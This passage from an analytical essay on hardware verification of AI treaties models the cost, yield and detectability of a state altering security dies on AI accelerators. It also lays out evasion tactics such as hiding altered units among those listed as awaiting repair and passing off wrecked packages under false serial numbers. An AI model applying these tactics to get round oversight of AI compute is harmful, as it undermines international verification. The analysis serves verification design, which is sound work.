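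The state needs 1/*y* attempts on average for each success. It therefore pays *c*/*y* for the work and loses (1 − *y*)/*y* packages, which makes the cost of each working altered accelerator

*F*/*k* + [*c* + (1 − *y*)*V*]/*y*.

The figures here use illustrative values of *F* = $50 million, *k* = 10,000, *c* = $2,000 and *V* = $30,000. At a yield of 80 per cent, each success costs $15,000, made up of $5,000 in development, $2,500 in work and $7,500 in ruined packages. The total falls to about $8,700 at a yield of 95 per cent and rises to $39,000 at 50 per cent. At a 50 per cent yield, ruined packages make up more than three-quarters of the cost, so a state would gain more from better technique than from cheaper labour.

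The model omits three factors. Yield would rise with practice, so early accelerators would cost more than later ones. The state might also be able to recover some memory stacks from failed packages. However, substitution requires extracting a key from each die, which lowers the yield. If extraction succeeds 90 per cent of the time and replacement 80 per cent, the overall yield is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

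Nobody has published a development cost for such an attack, but the $50 million falls within the $10 million to $100 million that Petrie and Aarne suggest for an outside team to develop a working flexHEG system. An attacker would have a narrower task than the designers, but might need to practise on many more packages, which are expensive.

### What do repairs and replacements cost?

The prices that workshops in China charge to repair accelerators are the nearest thing to a market price for *c*. American export rules bar Nvidia from servicing restricted accelerators there, so independent workshops do it. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, reports that about a dozen firms do this work. One charges $1,400 to $2,800 per accelerator and repairs up to 500 a month. Its test room has space for 256 servers and reproduces customers'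 data-centre conditions. Another firm repairs up to 200 a month for about 10 per cent of the accelerator's original price.

These firms mostly work outside the package. They test software, mend fans, diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. According to Shilov's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, they can probably also resolder a whole package to its board, but a cracked die or an interposer that has come apart is unrepairable. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repairers salvaging valuable silicon from dead boards and modifying parts by hand. A state could therefore recruit people already skilled at delicate soldering, but their current prices are only a lower bound on *c*, because replacing a die under resin is much harder.

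The best evidence for *V* is the price of a server with eight B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell accelerator. The Next Web (2026) gives an American list price of around $550,000, or about $69,000 per accelerator. This is somewhat too high for the package alone, since it includes the rest of the server, but some American listings run from $770,000 to $1.2 million.

In China the same server costs far more because it has to be smuggled in. The Next Web reported prices of about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million yuan ($1 million) in April 2026. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that traders in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million by November. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) relays similar prices that resellers gave the South China Morning Post. At $3 million per server,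 each accelerator costs $375,000.

These are asking prices, and some of the offers may be fraudulent. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* notes that the online listings are unverified and that people in the trade warned of middlemen and scammers. The price also rose more than fivefold in a year, which makes it unreliable for a long-term estimate.

The table below keeps *F* at $50 million and *k* at 10,000. It sets *c* at $7,000, about 10 per cent of the American price, for both sets of 2026 prices, because harder smuggling doesn't make a technician's work harder.

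| Yield | Illustrative values (*V* = $30,000, *c* = $2,000) | American price (*V* = $69,000, *c* = $7,000) | Chinese grey-market price (*V* = $375,000, *c* = $7,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $8,700 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
| 80% | $15,000 | $31,000 | $108,000 |
| 50% | $39,000 | $88,000 | $394,000 |

If work inside the package cost ten times as much as a repair, the middle figure at American prices would rise from $31,000 to about $110,000 per accelerator. For 10,000 accelerators, the total would rise from $310 million to about $1.1 billion.

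I would not rely heavily on any one cell, since neither *c* nor *y* has a published value for this job. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures, but they say the marginal cost per device is difficult to estimate. An enclosure would make each attempt more expensive and more likely to fail.

### When would altering be cheaper than buying?

A state that wants unmonitored accelerators can also buy them undeclared. If an undeclared accelerator costs *P*, altering a declared one is cheaper only when the yield is above

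(*V* + *c*)/(*V* + *P* − *F*/*k*).

If undeclared accelerators cost $69,000, the same as declared ones, the attack breaks even with smuggling at a yield of about 57 per cent. At lower yields, smuggling would be cheaper for the state.

A working treaty would make undeclared accelerators scarce, and the Chinese market gives some idea of how much that would raise their price. If the state can legally replace ruined packages at $69,000 each but an undeclared accelerator costs $375,000, the break-even yield falls to about 17 per cent. The state could then ruin four packages for every one it altered and still save money. Tight control of the supply chain therefore makes tampering more attractive, so the security die has to be harder to defeat. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for tampering, because smuggling, unlike tampering, adds an accelerator to the state's stock.

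### Would random inspection find them?

Suppose inspectors choose *n* accelerators at random from a fleet of *N*, of which *k* are altered. Each choice has a *k*/*N* chance of landing on an altered accelerator, and the inspection then recognises it with probability *s*. The chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *sk*/*N*)ⁿ.

The formula is approximate because it assumes inspectors could pick the same accelerator twice, but this matters little in a large fleet. In the earlier example, with 1 per cent altered and 300 inspected, the chance falls from 95 per cent at *s* = 1 to 78 per cent at *s* = 0.5 and 26 per cent at *s* = 0.1.

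Inspectors need to examine about 3*N*/(*sk*) accelerators for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that has been altered, where *N* is the fleet size, *k* is the number altered and *s* is the chance that an examination detects the alteration. A fleet of a million therefore needs no larger a sample than a fleet of 50,000 with the same share altered.

With a large fleet, the state can alter a useful number of accelerators while keeping the altered share small. A million accelerators is a plausible fleet size for a major power. American officials approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in 2026, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting. The next table assumes a fleet of a million, 300 inspections, perfect recognition, American prices and a yield of 80 per cent.

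| Accelerators altered | Cost of each | Total cost | Chance of discovery in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $526,000 | $53 million | 3% |
| 1,000 | $76,000 | $76 million | 26% |
| 10,000 | $31,000 | $310 million | 95% |
| 100,000 | $26,500 | $2.65 billion | Almost certain |

Altering more accelerators lowers the state's unit cost but raises its risk of being caught. A state that wanted to stay covert would probably accept a higher unit cost and alter fewer. If it altered 2,000, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, it would have a better than even chance of escaping detection in one round of inspections that examined 300 accelerators. Inspectors could respond by examining 3,000, which would raise the chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered units from 26 to 95 per cent.

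The value of *s* is less trustworthy than the rest of the formula. Inspectors might put it at 0.5 because they expect to recognise half of all swaps, or because they think their method is equally likely to catch every swap or none. In the second case, the chance of discovery with 1 per cent of packages altered is half of 95 per cent, or about 48 per cent, and a larger sample can never raise it above 50 per cent. The inspectors could find out which case applies only by testing their method on packages with swapped dies.

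Inspectors must also allow for false alarms. If an inspection wrongly flags 1 sound accelerator in 100, checking 300 from an honest fleet has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a more reliable second test, such as cutting the package open, before they accused anyone.

### Broken, lost and hidden accelerators

Random sampling fails if the state decides which accelerators are available to sample. Petrie and Aarne mention that a company under domestic regulation might tamper with a few devices and report them as lost or otherwise unavailable. A state could do this with more devices.

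The state could hide many altered accelerators among those awaiting ordinary repairs. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, as BNN Bloomberg reports, so between a fifth and a half of a heavily used fleet might need repair each year. If each repair takes two weeks, 0.8 to 1.9 per cent of the fleet is out of service at any moment. In a fleet of a million, the state could list all 10,000 altered accelerators as awaiting repair without the total looking unusual. Inspectors who sampled only working accelerators in their racks would not find any of them.

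Serial-number accounting closes much of this gap. Inspectors start from the register and require every accelerator on it to be in one of four groups:

registered = in service + under repair + verifiably destroyed + missing.

The inspectors then draw their 300 numbers from the whole register, and the state has to produce each accelerator, working or not. If it has hidden 1 per cent of the fleet and can't produce any of them, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one. A hidden accelerator is easier to detect than one left in the rack with a well-made counterfeit, because the inspectors can tell it is missing without an acoustic microscope. The parties would still have to agree on how many real losses to tolerate, since a state with an allowance of 0.1 per cent could lose 1,000 accelerators from a fleet of a million without penalty.

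Broken accelerators would still be hard to identify because a dead security die can't sign anything. The state could present a wrecked package labeled with the serial number of an accelerator that is running somewhere else. Inspectors would need a physical record from the factory, such as an image of the package's internal structure, to identify the wrecked package.

Aarne and Petrie also propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and having a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras in the data centre, placed so that they reveal nothing about the computations. Each device would also log when it was switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps. These logs should help against a transplant, since the genuine die would record the time it spent without power. They are much weaker against substitution, because a counterfeit die could be built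 to produce a false log.

Verified destruction would also make the state's failed alterations evidence of the attack. To get 10,000 working altered accelerators, the state would ruin about 530 packages at a yield of 95 per cent, 2,500 at 80 per cent and 10,000 at 50 per cent. It would have to hand over the ruined packages with marks of failed rework, report them missing, or disguise the damage as an ordinary fault. A state acting covertly may therefore want a high yield more to avoid detection than to save money.

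Accounting can only track accelerators that were registered to begin with. Aarne and Petrie think a census based on chipmakers' records could cover most accelerators, because a few companies hold the vast majority. They accept that it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours following chips through the supply chain over searching for hidden sites, partly because many small sites can now train a model together. But customers of the Chinese repair trade own accelerators that Nvidia could not legally have sold them, and a census that relied on sales records might put those accelerators in the wrong country.

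### People, secrecy and time

At a yield of 80 per cent, altering 10,000 accelerators takes 12,500 attempts. A workshop that handled 500 a month, the most that the larger firm in BNN Bloomberg's report manages with ordinary repairs, would need 25 months. Ten such workshops could finish in about two and a half months, but they would have to hide ten times as many people and machines.

Each additional participant makes exposure more likely. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the programme in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure over three years is 45 per cent for a team of 200 and 6 per cent for a team of 20. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and real leaks are not independent, but the comparison suggests that attacks a small group can carry out are easier to keep secret. Exploiting a logic flaw might need only a few engineers who know what they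 are doing it for. Physical work needs technicians, drivers, people to falsify the repair records, and data-centre staff who don't question the empty racks.

Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees were involved in the modifications, as an example of how large a corporate deception can get. They expect states to manage deceptions involving hundreds of people, since national security agencies already run covert programmes. Rival agencies would be looking for such efforts, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that these agencies might watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, unexplained buildings in satellite images, and companies that look like fronts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and as having strong precedent.

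The Biological Weapons Convention, which Petrie and Aarne cite as a case where imperfect verification still made cheating harder, is a less reassuring precedent than that suggests. It has no routine inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme's scale from defectors. A programme to alter 10,000 accelerators would be tiny by comparison.

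A state that leaves the agreement openly doesn't need to hide its workshops and can assign far more people. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts searching for flaws. The state's main constraint is time, because other governments will respond as soon as it leaves. If it has to remove or disable each die by hand, 20 workshops that each handle 500 accelerators a month would need ten months for 100,000. It could unlock the whole fleet in the time it takes to install an update if it has found a flaw that software can exploit.
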